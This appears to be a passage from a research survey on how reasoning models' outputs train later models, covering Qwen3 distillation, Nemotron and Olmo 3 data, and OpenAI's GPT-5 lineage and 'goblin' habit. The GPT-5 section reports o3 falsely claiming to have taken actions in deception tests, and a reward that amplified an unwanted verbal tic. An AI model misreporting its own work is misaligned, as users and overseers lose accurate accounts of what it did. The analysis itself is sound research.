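| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 40.1 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.8 | 55.9 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0 | 62.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.3 | 64.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.4 | 65.8 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-32B (teacher) | 81.4 | 68.4 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (teacher) | 85.7 | 71.1 | 70.7 |

The 4-billion-parameter model comes within eight points of Qwen3-32B on competition mathematics but trails it by more than 12 on science. R1's small students showed the same pattern. The smallest model gained little from the process, so a student evidently needs a certain capacity to use a teacher's way of reasoning.

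### Distillation against direct RL

To compare on-policy distillation with RL, Qwen took an 8-billion-parameter model that had finished the stored-answer stage and trained one copy with each method, using only mathematics and programming questions. The figures in brackets are pass@64.

| Test | Stored answers only | Then RL | Then on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 (90.0) | 67.6 (90.0) | 74.4 (93.3) |
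| AIME 2025 | 42.8 (83.3) | 55.5 (83.3) | 65.5 (86.7) |
| MATH-500 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better than RL on every test shown, with a tenth of the compute. It gives the student far more feedback on each answer. For a 10,000-token answer, the teacher's probabilities provide a target for every token, while RL with a right-or-wrong reward provides a single score.

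Qwen's test of RL is fairer than DeepSeek's, which started from a base model that presumably failed many problems on every attempt. Before RL, Qwen's student could already solve 90% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in 64 tries, so RL had plenty of correct answers to reward. The gap between distillation and RL is accordingly smaller, at seven points on AIME 2024 compared with 26 in DeepSeek's test. But both models in Qwen's test had first been trained on the teachers' stored answers, so the RL model's performance did not come from RL alone.

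Yang and colleagues take the higher pass@64 as a sign that distillation widened the range of problems the student can solve, while RL did not. The evidence for this is thin because each AIME has only 30 problems. The rise from 90.0% to 93.3% is one more problem solved, as is the rise on AIME 2025.

The 1,800 GPU hours also exclude the compute used to train the teacher. A developer with no strong model would first have to run RL on one. Qwen could spread that compute over six students, and distillation is attractive to any company with a large family of models for the same reason.

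### Later Qwen models

Qwen continued to use older models to train newer ones. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on models that also handle images, says that strong-to-weak distillation was used for the smaller models in that family too. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech encoder trained on 40 million hours of audio, with text generated by an earlier Qwen speech-recognition model. Transcripts can pass on few habits of reasoning, so the encoder descends from that model through text in a weaker sense than Qwen3 descends from QwQ-32B.

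Alibaba has said much less about which models write the training data for its flagships. Its description of Qwen3.5 emphasises very large-scale RL, but Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* calls the details sparse. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* lists that model's training data and methods as undisclosed, apart from a high-level description of its RL. In August 2026, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its first downloadable model of that tier, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The weights alone don't show which models wrote the training data. Deutscher (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*, describes the architecture and cost of the next flagship, launched in November, but mentions no source of training data.

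The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a programming model, gives the most detailed later account. Qwen started with Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter base model, and mid-trained it on trillions of tokens, most of them from existing code and web pages. A larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct, prepared or wrote part of the rest by turning web pages into clean documents, writing questions and answers based on web pages, and working through programming tasks as an agent. Qwen kept records of the larger model's agent work only if it had finished the task, ended properly and made no malformed tool calls.

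Cleaning up the web pages raised the score on EvalPlus, a programming test, from 54.4% to 63.1%. More mid-training on the agent records kept improving results on tests that used the same agent software as the records, but the gains carried over only weakly to other software. The student seems to have learned a good deal about operating that particular software, as well as how to fix programs.

Qwen also found that the larger model sometimes invented references and web addresses when it rewrote pages in the style of Wikipedia. To keep this from spreading, Qwen limited the model to rewriting that preserved the original content. Qwen also tried to use as little synthetic text as it needed, because too much can make a model's answers less varied and the model harder to adapt later.

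After mid-training, the pipeline resembles the one DeepSeek used for V3.2. Qwen fine-tuned the model, trained several expert models from it, and distilled their abilities back into a single model. Some of the fine-tuning answers came from what Qwen calls its "strongest in-house models", which it does not name.

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) criticizes technical reports, including Qwen3-Coder-Next's, for rarely explaining how developers build, filter and weight their mid-training data. This criticism is only partly fair for Qwen3, because Qwen names the teacher and the main filters but doesn't give the share of mid-training tokens that the teacher wrote.

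Qwen released a base version of Qwen3-Coder-Next alongside the finished one. If that version was saved after mid-training, as seems likely, this "base" model had already been trained on another model's agent work. In describing the mid-training data, Qwen doesn't say whether the 480-billion-parameter teacher had been through RL, so this isn't a documented case of RL affecting a base model either.

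## Nemotron and Olmo 3: reasoning traces in base models

Qwen used older models to write pretraining text for Qwen3 but doesn't say whether any of them had been through RL. The chip company NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, do name reasoning models that generated some of their base models' training data. In these two cases, RL could influence the new model before any post-training. Most of the named teachers come from DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the lineage mostly runs from one developer's model to another's rather than from a model to its own successor.

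### Who wrote Nemotron Nano 2's pretraining data

NVIDIA released Nemotron Nano 2, a reasoning model, in August 2025. Its base version has 12 billion parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens. NVIDIA also published 6.6 trillion tokens of pretraining data, including a large set of questions with worked answers. In the base model's documentation, NVIDIA (2025) names the models that wrote most of the synthetic text. These are some of the larger sets whose authors had learned from RL, either directly or through another model:

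| Dataset | Tokens | Models that wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded web pages | 415.8 billion | Qwen3-30B-A3B; Mistral-NeMo-12B |
| Competition mathematics | 40.1 billion | DeepSeek-R1 |
| PrismMath (mathematics problems) | 4.6 billion | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B; two Qwen2.5 chat models |
| Logic, law-school and algebra questions | 4.2 billion | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| More questions of the same kinds | 4.0 billion | DeepSeek-V3; V3-0324 |
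| General exam questions | 0.5 billion | DeepSeek-R1 |

The competition mathematics data from R1 is nine times the size of the dataset DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. PrismMath is smaller but comes from a longer chain of models. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek fine-tuned it on text that came mostly from Dev2, and NVIDIA then used the resulting model to help make data for Nemotron.

The reworded web pages are the largest set but probably carry the least reasoning, since Qwen3-30B-A3B was only restating what a page already contained.

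### How much of the training it made up

NVIDIA puts questions with worked answers in a category that it calls SFT-style data. It increased the category's share as pretraining went on, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025):

| Phase of pretraining | Tokens | SFT-style share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 trillion | 3.1% |
| Second | 6 trillion | 18.9% |
| Third | 2 trillion | 42.9% |

That comes to about 2.4 trillion tokens, or 12% of pretraining. NVIDIA had only 339 billion distinct tokens of such data, so the model went through them about seven times on average. Post-training used roughly 90 billion tokens in total, so the "base" model had already trained on 26 times that much SFT-style text.

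Reasoning models wrote only part of this. R1's two sets make up 12% of the distinct SFT-style tokens. NVIDIA doesn't give sizes for some other sets, including competition mathematics by Qwen2.5 models, so outsiders can't calculate the full share. If NVIDIA repeated R1's mathematics as often as its other science and mathematics questions, the model trained on about 280 billion tokens of it, or 1.4% of all pretraining tokens.

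NVIDIA tested the logic, law-school and algebra questions, which are one small part of the mix. V3 wrote step-by-step solutions to them, and NVIDIA kept the solutions whose answer won a majority vote. A vote measures agreement, so it also keeps any mistake that the model makes consistently. NVIDIA then took an older 8-billion-parameter model, already trained on 14.5 trillion tokens, and trained it on 100 billion more, replacing some web text with these questions so that the questions made up 5% of the total. The comparison model trained on the usual mix.

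Five billion tokens of these questions raised the base model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam with ten options per question, from 44.2% to 56.4%. Mathematics improved by about two points, while programming and common-sense reasoning hardly changed. V3 had learned from an internal R1 through its experts, so some of the gain may come from RL on that model. The gain could also come from practice at reasoning through multiple-choice questions, regardless of which model wrote the solutions.

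The finished base model is unusually good at competition mathematics. It solves 17 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with six for Qwen3-8B-Base. The two models differ in size and in most of their data, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of R1's text.

### Nemotron 3: a teacher that answers its own questions

For its next model, NVIDIA built a pretraining set around a single reasoning model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the procedure:

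1. NVIDIA selected about 14 million advanced scientific documents from the web and ordered them so that any given number would cover as many topics as possible.
2. It showed an excerpt from each document to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, a later version of one of Qwen's two flagships, and asked for a difficult graduate-level question inspired by it.
3. It gave the question back to the same model without the excerpt and collected the reasoning trace and answer.
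4. It removed "model-specific idiosyncrasies" from the traces and limited their length.

The resulting dataset had 4.3 million examples totaling 31.7 billion tokens. That is 0.13% of the 25 trillion pretraining tokens if NVIDIA used each example once, but the actual share is unclear because NVIDIA reports the mix by category, not by dataset. One stated aim was to demonstrate scientific reasoning that post-training, which included RL, could then reinforce.

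DeepSeek and Qwen chose traces for fine-tuning mainly by whether the final answer was right. NVIDIA describes no such check here, and the questions were new, so there were no known answers to compare against. NVIDIA's base model learned from the teacher's mistakes as well as its successes. NVIDIA also doesn't say which idiosyncrasies it removed.

The examples average about 7,400 tokens, which is far longer than the 8,192 characters the report gives as the length limit, so the limit is presumably in tokens. An average so close to the limit suggests that NVIDIA cut many traces off at the limit instead of discarding them. The student may have trained on a lot of reasoning that never reached an answer.

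NVIDIA's documents differ slightly on the teacher. NVIDIA's *nemotron-3-nano-30b-a3b* (2025), the finished model's card, lists QwQ-32B as the source of a 28.1-billion-token dataset based on the same web collection. This could be another dataset or the same one under a different name. Either way, a reasoning model from Alibaba wrote the data. The card also includes the line "Improved using Qwen".

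Nemotron 3 Nano's pretraining included other text from reasoning models. R1 answered another collection of mathematics and programming problems. Qwen3-32B rewrote all of NVIDIA's raw Python code in a cleaner style and translated the Python files into C++. NVIDIA checked the rewritten code for syntax errors and scored its quality with a standard program, but any coding habit that the program doesn't penalise would pass these checks.

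During internal audits, NVIDIA found that some teachers' traces and answers in the fine-tuning data promoted nationalistic narratives or implicitly took the side of particular political entities. It deleted every example that matched patterns such as "our nation" or "our values", but keyword filters miss the same attitude expressed in different words. NVIDIA describes this filter only for the fine-tuning data, although R1 and the Qwen3 thinking model also wrote pretraining text. The audits are direct evidence of unwanted traits in teachers' text, but they don't show that any student picked them up.

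NVIDIA extended the practice to moral questions with Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model released in June 2026. Nemotron Nano 2's pretraining data had included 327 million tokens of multiple-choice questions about moral situations, which NVIDIA made with an older model, Mixtral-8x22B. For Ultra, NVIDIA took a sample of these questions and had the Qwen3 thinking model write out the reasoning (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). NVIDIA's base model thus learned partly from how another company's RL-trained model reasons about right and wrong. NVIDIA reports no measurement of the effect in its description of the dataset.

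### Reasoning data in pretraining: a controlled test

NVIDIA justifies the SFT-style data in Ultra's pretraining by citing research by Akter and colleagues, probably an experiment that began as an internship project at the company. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, pretrained four models from random weights. Each had 8 billion parameters and trained on one trillion tokens. The baseline had no reasoning data. For the other three, 20% of the tokens came from one of these sources:

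- **Long traces.** This set has 1.2 million examples from the OpenThoughts project, which used QwQ-32B as the teacher. They average more than 10,000 tokens.
- **Varied answers.** This is the public set of SFT-style data from Nemotron Nano 2, with 336 billion tokens. Its answers average only about 550 tokens.
- **Both sets combined.**

All four models then went through SFT on 4.8 million samples. The scores below are for SFT on the long traces. Akter and colleagues then gave two of the models the same RL, which was one pass of GRPO over problems from many subjects, with verifiable rewards. Each column averages a different group of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

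| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| Long traces | 55.0 | 37.3 | – |
| Varied answers | 64.1 | 46.7 | – |
| Both | 64.1 | 50.9 | 56.7 |

Reasoning data in pretraining clearly helped, and the advantage remained after the models went through the same later training. But most of the benefit came from the varied answers, which are too short to be mainly reasoning traces. The experiment is therefore better evidence that worked answers help in pretraining than that the effects of RL pass to later models.

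The model pretrained on long traces is the closest test of that inheritance, since all of its reasoning data came from a model trained by RL. It beat the baseline by 2.3 points after pretraining and by 7.4 after SFT. The comparison with the varied answers may understate the benefit of long traces. The long traces contain over 12 billion tokens, so filling a fifth of the training budget meant repeating them up to about 16 times. The average trace was also longer than the 8,192 tokens the model could process at once during pretraining, so it rarely trained on a complete long solution.

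Adding the long traces to the varied answers made no difference right after pretraining but raised scores by 4.2 points after SFT. Akter and colleagues call this a latent effect. If it holds up, a base model's benchmark scores may not reflect everything it learned from a reasoning model. But Akter and colleagues trained only one model on each mix, and a difference of four points could be partly due to chance.

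### Whether the baseline can catch up

Akter and colleagues then gave the baseline twice as much SFT. Its average rose to 34.0, still below the 37.3 of the weakest model pretrained with reasoning data. They conclude that extra fine-tuning can't replace reasoning data in pretraining.

The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. The reported gain of 7.4 points from doubling is relative to a score of 26.6, which seems to be an average over several fine-tuning datasets. Relative to the baseline fine-tuned on the long traces, the gain is 4.1 points. That closes more than half of the gap to the model pretrained on long traces, but only a fifth of the gap to the best model.

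Most of what remains between the doubled baseline and the long-trace model comes from one programming test:

| Area | Baseline, double SFT | Long traces in pretraining, normal SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 48.1 | 50.5 |
| Science | 40.7 | 40.0 |
| Programming | 14.6 | 24.8 |
| Following instructions | 32.7 | 34.1 |

The amount of reasoning text wasn't equal either. At 10,000 tokens per example, normal SFT is about 48 billion tokens and double SFT about 96 billion. A model with reasoning data in both stages trained on nearly 250 billion. To separate the effect of the data's timing from the effect of its amount, the researchers would have had to give the baseline much more SFT data than the doubled run used.

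They also write that the advantage keeps growing through RL. Their detailed results don't support this. On the eight tests that they report after RL, the best model led the baseline by 20.8 points before RL and 18.7 after it. The lead shrank in mathematics and grew on the two MMLU exams, of which MMLU is the easier, with four options per question:

| Test | Baseline: pretraining → SFT → RL | Both sets: pretraining → SFT → RL |
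|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 59.7 → 81.2 → 83.8 | 85.1 → 92.8 → 93.1 |
| MATH-500 | 34.6 → 69.9 → 72.1 | 59.6 → 90.9 → 87.1 |
| MMLU | 61.7 → 52.1 → 41.1 | 65.4 → 73.5 → 72.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.6 → 39.5 → 36.7 | 43.6 → 55.5 → 56.9 |

The baseline's MMLU score fell by 20 points over post-training, but the model probably forgot less than that drop suggests. After SFT it scored 15.9% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer. The varied answers include many multiple-choice questions, and part of their benefit may come from teaching the models to finish such questions properly.

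On AIME 2024, where format matters much less, the best model still scored 45.2% after RL, compared with 12.3% for the baseline. This result, the strongest in the study, shows that two models with the same SFT and RL can score very differently because of their pretraining data.

The same data can also help at one stage and hurt at another. In experiments by Akter and colleagues, the three models with reasoning data in pretraining averaged 31.5 after SFT on the varied answers and 45.0 after SFT on the long traces. Doubling the varied answers in SFT lowered one model's mathematics score from 28.4 to 23.5. Keeping only the answers longer than 4,096 tokens, about 2% of the set, raised that model's overall average from 32.8 to 42.7.

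### Olmo 3's mid-training mix

Ai2 added reasoning traces later in training than NVIDIA did. After ordinary pretraining, Olmo 3 Base went through mid-training on 100 billion tokens, which Ai2 sampled from a larger pool. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists nine synthetic datasets in the mix under the heading "thinking":

| Dataset | Tokens in the pool | Tokens in the mix |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ Reasoning Traces | 4.77 billion | 1.87 billion |
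| General Reasoning Mix | 2.48 billion | 1.87 billion |
| Llama Nemotron Reasoning Traces | 20.9 billion | 1.25 billion |
| OpenThoughts2 Reasoning Traces | 5.6 billion | 1.25 billion |
| OMR Rewrite FullThoughts | 0.85 billion | 0.85 billion |
| Code Meta-Reasoning | 1.27 billion | 0.46 billion |
| Math Meta-Reasoning | 1.05 billion | 0.38 billion |
| Gemini Reasoning Traces | 0.25 billion | 0.25 billion |
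| Program-Verifiable | 0.44 billion | 0.16 billion |

Together they account for 8.3 billion tokens, or 8.3% of the mix. That is almost twice as much text as in the 800,000 samples used to teach R1 to reason. Ai2 calls the model trained on this mix a base model.

Two of the datasets are named after the models that wrote them, Alibaba's QwQ and Google's Gemini. DeepSeek-R1 wrote much of the reasoning in the Llama Nemotron and OpenThoughts2 sets. NVIDIA assembled the Llama Nemotron set for its own models, so R1's text in it reached Olmo 3 through a third organisation.

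Ai2 used all of the Gemini traces and 39% of the QwQ traces but only 6% of the Llama Nemotron traces. As a result, neither the largest available dataset nor any single teacher's style dominated.

### Following the QwQ traces to a checkpoint

Ai2 publishes its training data and checkpoints, so a reader can follow a dataset from teacher to student. The QwQ traces are a good example because their origin is also public.

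The teacher is QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained by RL from Qwen2.5-32B. The QwQ set has 438,000 documents averaging 10,900 tokens in Ai2's pool, and 401,000 averaging 4,700 in the mix. Ai2 probably split long traces into pieces, since the Gemini set has the same number of tokens in both but goes from 55,200 documents in the pool to 85,100 in the mix. Readers can count how often a habit such as "wait, let me check" occurs in these documents.

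The next step is to compare the checkpoints from before and after mid-training. The simplest measurement is the probability that each gives to the phrase partway through a solution. If the probability rises sharply, mid-training taught the habit or strengthened it. The comparison can't isolate the effect of QwQ's text, because the other 98% of the mix, which includes eight more sets of reasoning data, also changed the model.

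To isolate the effect of the QwQ traces, a researcher would have to repeat the mid-training with other text in their place. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, this takes about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. An NVIDIA H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 3,000 hours. That is expensive for a university group, but it is only about 3% of the GPU hours DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

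Ai2 has also built a tool, described in *OLMoTrace* (2025), that highlights passages in a model's answer that match its training data and shows the matching documents. For the largest Olmo 2 model, it searches 3.2 billion documents from all stages of training. A match shows that the words were in the data, but not that a particular document caused the model to write them. A common phrase like "let me check" may match thousands of documents, some written by people and some by models.

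Like Olmo 3, Instella-MoE, a 16-billion-parameter model from the chip company AMD, used Ai2's mix for mid-training, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). Its developers trained three versions of the model on slightly different variants of the mix, one with the full General Reasoning and meta-reasoning sets, and averaged the models' weights. QwQ's traces have thus entered base models from two more organisations, neither of which had to run QwQ again.

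### What this means for RL from the base model

Ai2 has also run RL on Olmo 3 Base without SFT first, much as DeepSeek did with V3-Base to make R1-Zero. But Olmo 3 Base had already trained on billions of tokens from reasoning models, whereas DeepSeek says it added no synthetic data to V3-Base's pretraining.

RL can reward only what a model samples, so it should reinforce rechecking much sooner in a base model that has already learned the habit from reasoning traces. If rechecking becomes common when RL starts from Olmo 3 Base, that run alone isn't enough to tell whether RL produced the habit or amplified one the model had learned from QwQ and R1 traces.

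These experiments are still useful for comparing RL methods, since every method starts from the same checkpoint. But they are poor evidence about whether RL can produce long reasoning in a model that was never trained on any. That question also matters in disputes over other base models. With Olmo 3, at least, researchers can look up what the base model was trained on and run the same RL from a checkpoint saved before mid-training.

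ByteDance's 36-billion-parameter model Seed-OSS allows a more direct comparison. ByteDance released two base versions, one pretrained with synthetic instruction data and one without, because such data can affect research on post-training. A researcher can give both versions the same RL and see how much the result depends on the synthetic data. Instruction data includes more than reasoning traces, so a difference between the two versions would not by itself indicate that an earlier model's RL was the cause.

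## GPT-5: lessons from o3 and the goblin habit

NVIDIA and Ai2 name the models that wrote much of their synthetic data, and anyone can download large parts of that data. OpenAI publishes far less about its GPT-5 models. It has said that it used an earlier reasoning model, o3, to help teach GPT-5, and has traced an odd verbal habit in the later GPT-5 models to a reward it used in RL.

### Gwern's argument about o1

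In January 2025 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that much of the point of a model like o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was to write training data for the next one (quoted in Willison 2025). Gwern wrote that every problem o1 solves becomes a training example for o3. If o1 tries several approaches that fail before it finds the answer, a developer can remove those attempts and train the successor on the solution that remains.

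Gwern compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. AlphaZero searched many moves ahead to find better moves than its neural network would have picked without searching. DeepMind then trained the network to pick those moves directly, so the next search started from a stronger network. In a reasoning model, the long trace corresponds to the search. Gwern cited Noam Brown of OpenAI, who often says that even a short but effective search can match a model hundreds or thousands of times larger. Training on the results is therefore a little like training on data from a future model. A company might even keep its best model private, because using it to write training data could be worth more than selling it as a product.

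The comparison holds only where answers can be checked, since every game of Go ends in a clear win or loss.

Cutting the dead ends would also change what the successor learns. R1's traces kept much of their rechecking, and the models trained on them learned to recheck. A model trained only on clean solutions would have no examples of noticing a mistake and backtracking, so it would have to learn that from its own RL or other data.

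Gwern was guessing at OpenAI's plans from outside. He later added that he did not think OpenAI had achieved human-level general AI or was about to, and that he was trying to work out what its staff believed. He also allowed that o1-style training might work only once, causing a sudden jump in scores before progress returned to normal. But his argument did describe something developers could do, since DeepSeek had reported a month earlier that an internal R1 helped to teach V3.

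### What OpenAI said about o3

OpenAI confirmed part of the idea when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. In the launch broadcast, transcribed under The Sun's *LIVE* (2025), the researcher Sébastien Bubeck said OpenAI had used o3 to write a "synthetic curriculum" to teach GPT-5 complex topics in a way that ordinary web text could not. He said this "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop", in which each generation of models does more to improve the training data for the next.

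Bubeck spoke for less than two minutes and left out most of what one would need to judge the claim:

- how much text o3 wrote
- whether GPT-5 trained on it during pretraining, mid-training or fine-tuning
- whether it included o3's reasoning traces, or only explanations and exercises
- how OpenAI checked it
- how well GPT-5 would have done without it.

He did contrast the curriculum with web text and said that pretraining and reasoning were starting to interact more deeply. These remarks suggest that the curriculum was used in pretraining or mid-training, but they don't confirm it.

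Whether the curriculum included reasoning traces could matter a good deal. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), student models trained on exact reasoning traces did better at coding and defensive security work, after SFT and light RL, than those trained on high-level summaries.

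It is also unclear which GPT-5 model learned from o3. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, gpt-5-main, that succeeds GPT-4o, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, that succeeds o3. A router sends each question to one of them. The card's section on training data mentions neither o3 nor a curriculum. It lists public web data, data from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers, a description that Willison called vague.

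OpenAI says gpt-5-thinking learned to reason through RL. Its improvement over o3, such as the rise from 69.1% to 74.9% on the programming test SWE-bench, could therefore come from its own RL, the curriculum or any other change in training. To isolate o3's contribution, OpenAI would have to train a second GPT-5 on the same amount of text about the same topics, written by a model that had not learned to reason through RL.

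The system card does contain one useful comparison of habits. o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions that it had not taken, and OpenAI tested both reasoning models for this kind of deception:

| Test | Deceptive answers, o3 | Deceptive answers, gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle that can't be overcome | 47% | 17% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about an image that isn't there | 87% | 9% |

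OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish them. If gpt-5-thinking did learn from o3's text, it evidently did not acquire o3's faults at full strength. Either the curriculum contained few examples of those faults, or later RL removed most of what the model had picked up from them.

### The chain after GPT-5

In summaries prepared for the EU's AI Act, OpenAI has named some of the models that wrote synthetic training data for its later models. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) lists GPT-5, the o-series (the family of o1 and o3) and the GPT-4 family among them. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) names GPT-5.4. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), on the model OpenAI released in September 2026, names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

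OpenAI also states that none of these three models is "a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". If "prior model" includes unreleased checkpoints, each of the three can have inherited only text and judgments from its predecessors, not weights. In that case, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra resemble DeepSeek-V4, which also started from new weights and learned from older models' output.

These documents are better evidence than a remark at a launch event, but they also don't state how much data the models wrote, which training stages used it or what effect it had. OpenAI says it also used unnamed specialised internal and third-party models to write examples for purposes such as reasoning, coding and safety. AIAL's *GPT-5.5* (2026), an outside assessment of an earlier version of the GPT-5.5 summary, notes that the list of named models may be incomplete and may not identify each model uniquely.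 It gave that version a C+ for transparency.

### Tracing the goblins to a reward

OpenAI has published one detailed account of how a habit spread through this series. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes models that kept using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

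The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. By those figures, Nerdy answers mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers did.

The Nerdy system prompt can explain part of that gap without any effect from training. It told the model to use language playfully and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which might well lead a model to mention goblins. But the habit also seemed to grow from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it.

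To find out, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers that the model had written during RL. Codex compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't, and looked at how each reward had scored them. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

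OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. The smallest number of datasets that produces 76.2% is 21, with the reward favoring creatures in 16 of them. If there were 21 and the reward had no overall tendency to favor creatures, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 1% of the time. The chance of a false alarm is somewhat higher because OpenAI was looking through its reward signals for one that stood out, but it would be lower if there were more datasets.

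The audit also doesn't establish whether the reward favored the creatures themselves, as OpenAI concludes, or playful answers in general, which happen to contain more creatures. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answers and scoring them again would show which. RL would have made the word more common in either case, just as selection made "hold on" more common in the worked example even though it wasn't rewarded.

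### From one personality to the others

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But it found that the model's rate of mentioning the creatures grew during training by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt.

Two rates can rise by the same proportion but by different amounts. Suppose the model initially mentions goblins 780 times per 10,000 answers with the Nerdy prompt and 10 times without it, which matches the ratio above. If both rates double, the Nerdy rate rises by 780 and the other by only 10. The smaller rise still matters because ChatGPT writes nearly all of its answers without the prompt.

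The habit probably spread because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an adjustment that makes a word more likely after one prompt tends to make it more likely after others, unless something in training counteracts this. DeepSeek had relied on the same effect to bring R1's style into the ordinary answers of V3's experts, and OpenAI got a similar result by accident.

OpenAI concludes that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training. This is the most plausible explanation, but another reward that slightly favored creatures under every prompt would also have made the two rates rise together. Training the same model without the Nerdy reward could have ruled out that explanation.

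Up to this point the habit has spread only within one model. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that can carry it further:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in rollouts, the answers that the model writes during RL.
4. OpenAI uses model-written rollouts for SFT.
5. The model becomes still more comfortable producing the tic.

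The habit can pass to another model at step 4. One model's rollout can go into the SFT data of its successor, which then learns the habit without having been rewarded for it. OpenAI mentions that old answers can also be reused in preference data. A reward model trained on that data could learn to favor the habit and pass it on through its scores.

The reward in steps 1 to 3 selects for the tic, so the tic can become more frequent with each pass through the loop. Copying alone would only preserve its frequency.

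Another possible cause is that answers written under the Nerdy prompt were used for training without it. Suppose a developer collects answers in the proportions OpenAI reports, with 2.5% of them Nerdy, and removes the personality prompts before SFT. The whole dataset would have almost three times as many goblins per answer as its non-Nerdy part. A student trained on it would learn this higher rate as its default, even though nobody selected for goblins at this step. OpenAI doesn't say which rollouts it reused or whether it kept their prompts.

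### The fixes

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4. Mentions of goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking because users could no longer select the prompt that produced most of them. But the cause of the habit remained in training, so future models could still acquire it. OpenAI therefore also removed the reward signal that favored creatures, so that RL would stop producing the habit, and filtered training data containing creature words, so that future models would not learn it from old answers.

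The filter catches only words that someone has thought to look for. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's SFT data, and on further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so deleting every example that mentioned an animal would have removed useful data. A word filter also can't catch the overfamiliar style that users originally complained about if the text mentions no creatures.

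These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex. OpenAI responded by adding an instruction to Codex's prompt that forbade talking about certain creatures, which Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* lists as goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

An instruction like this changes what users see without changing the weights. For users who want the goblins back, OpenAI published a command that starts Codex with every line mentioning goblins removed from its instructions. If OpenAI later collects training data from GPT-5.5 without the instruction, the habit can return through that data.

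GPT-6 Astra will be an informative case because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both wrote some of its training data, and OpenAI had found the reward and begun filtering months before the model's release. If GPT-6 Astra rarely mentions goblins in ordinary conversation, the two measures together probably worked. If it still mentions them often, the filter may have missed some of the data that carries the habit, or a different reward could have revived it.

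### Did GPT-5.5 inherit the habit?

GPT-5.5 is the most interesting model for studying inheritance. OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding Nerdy answers.

There is good circumstantial evidence that GPT-5.5 picked up the habit from text. Its SFT data contained many examples with the words, and GPT-5.4, which had the habit, wrote some of its synthetic data. OpenAI states that GPT-5.5 is not a fine-tune of a prior model, so it probably did not inherit the habit from an earlier model's weights.

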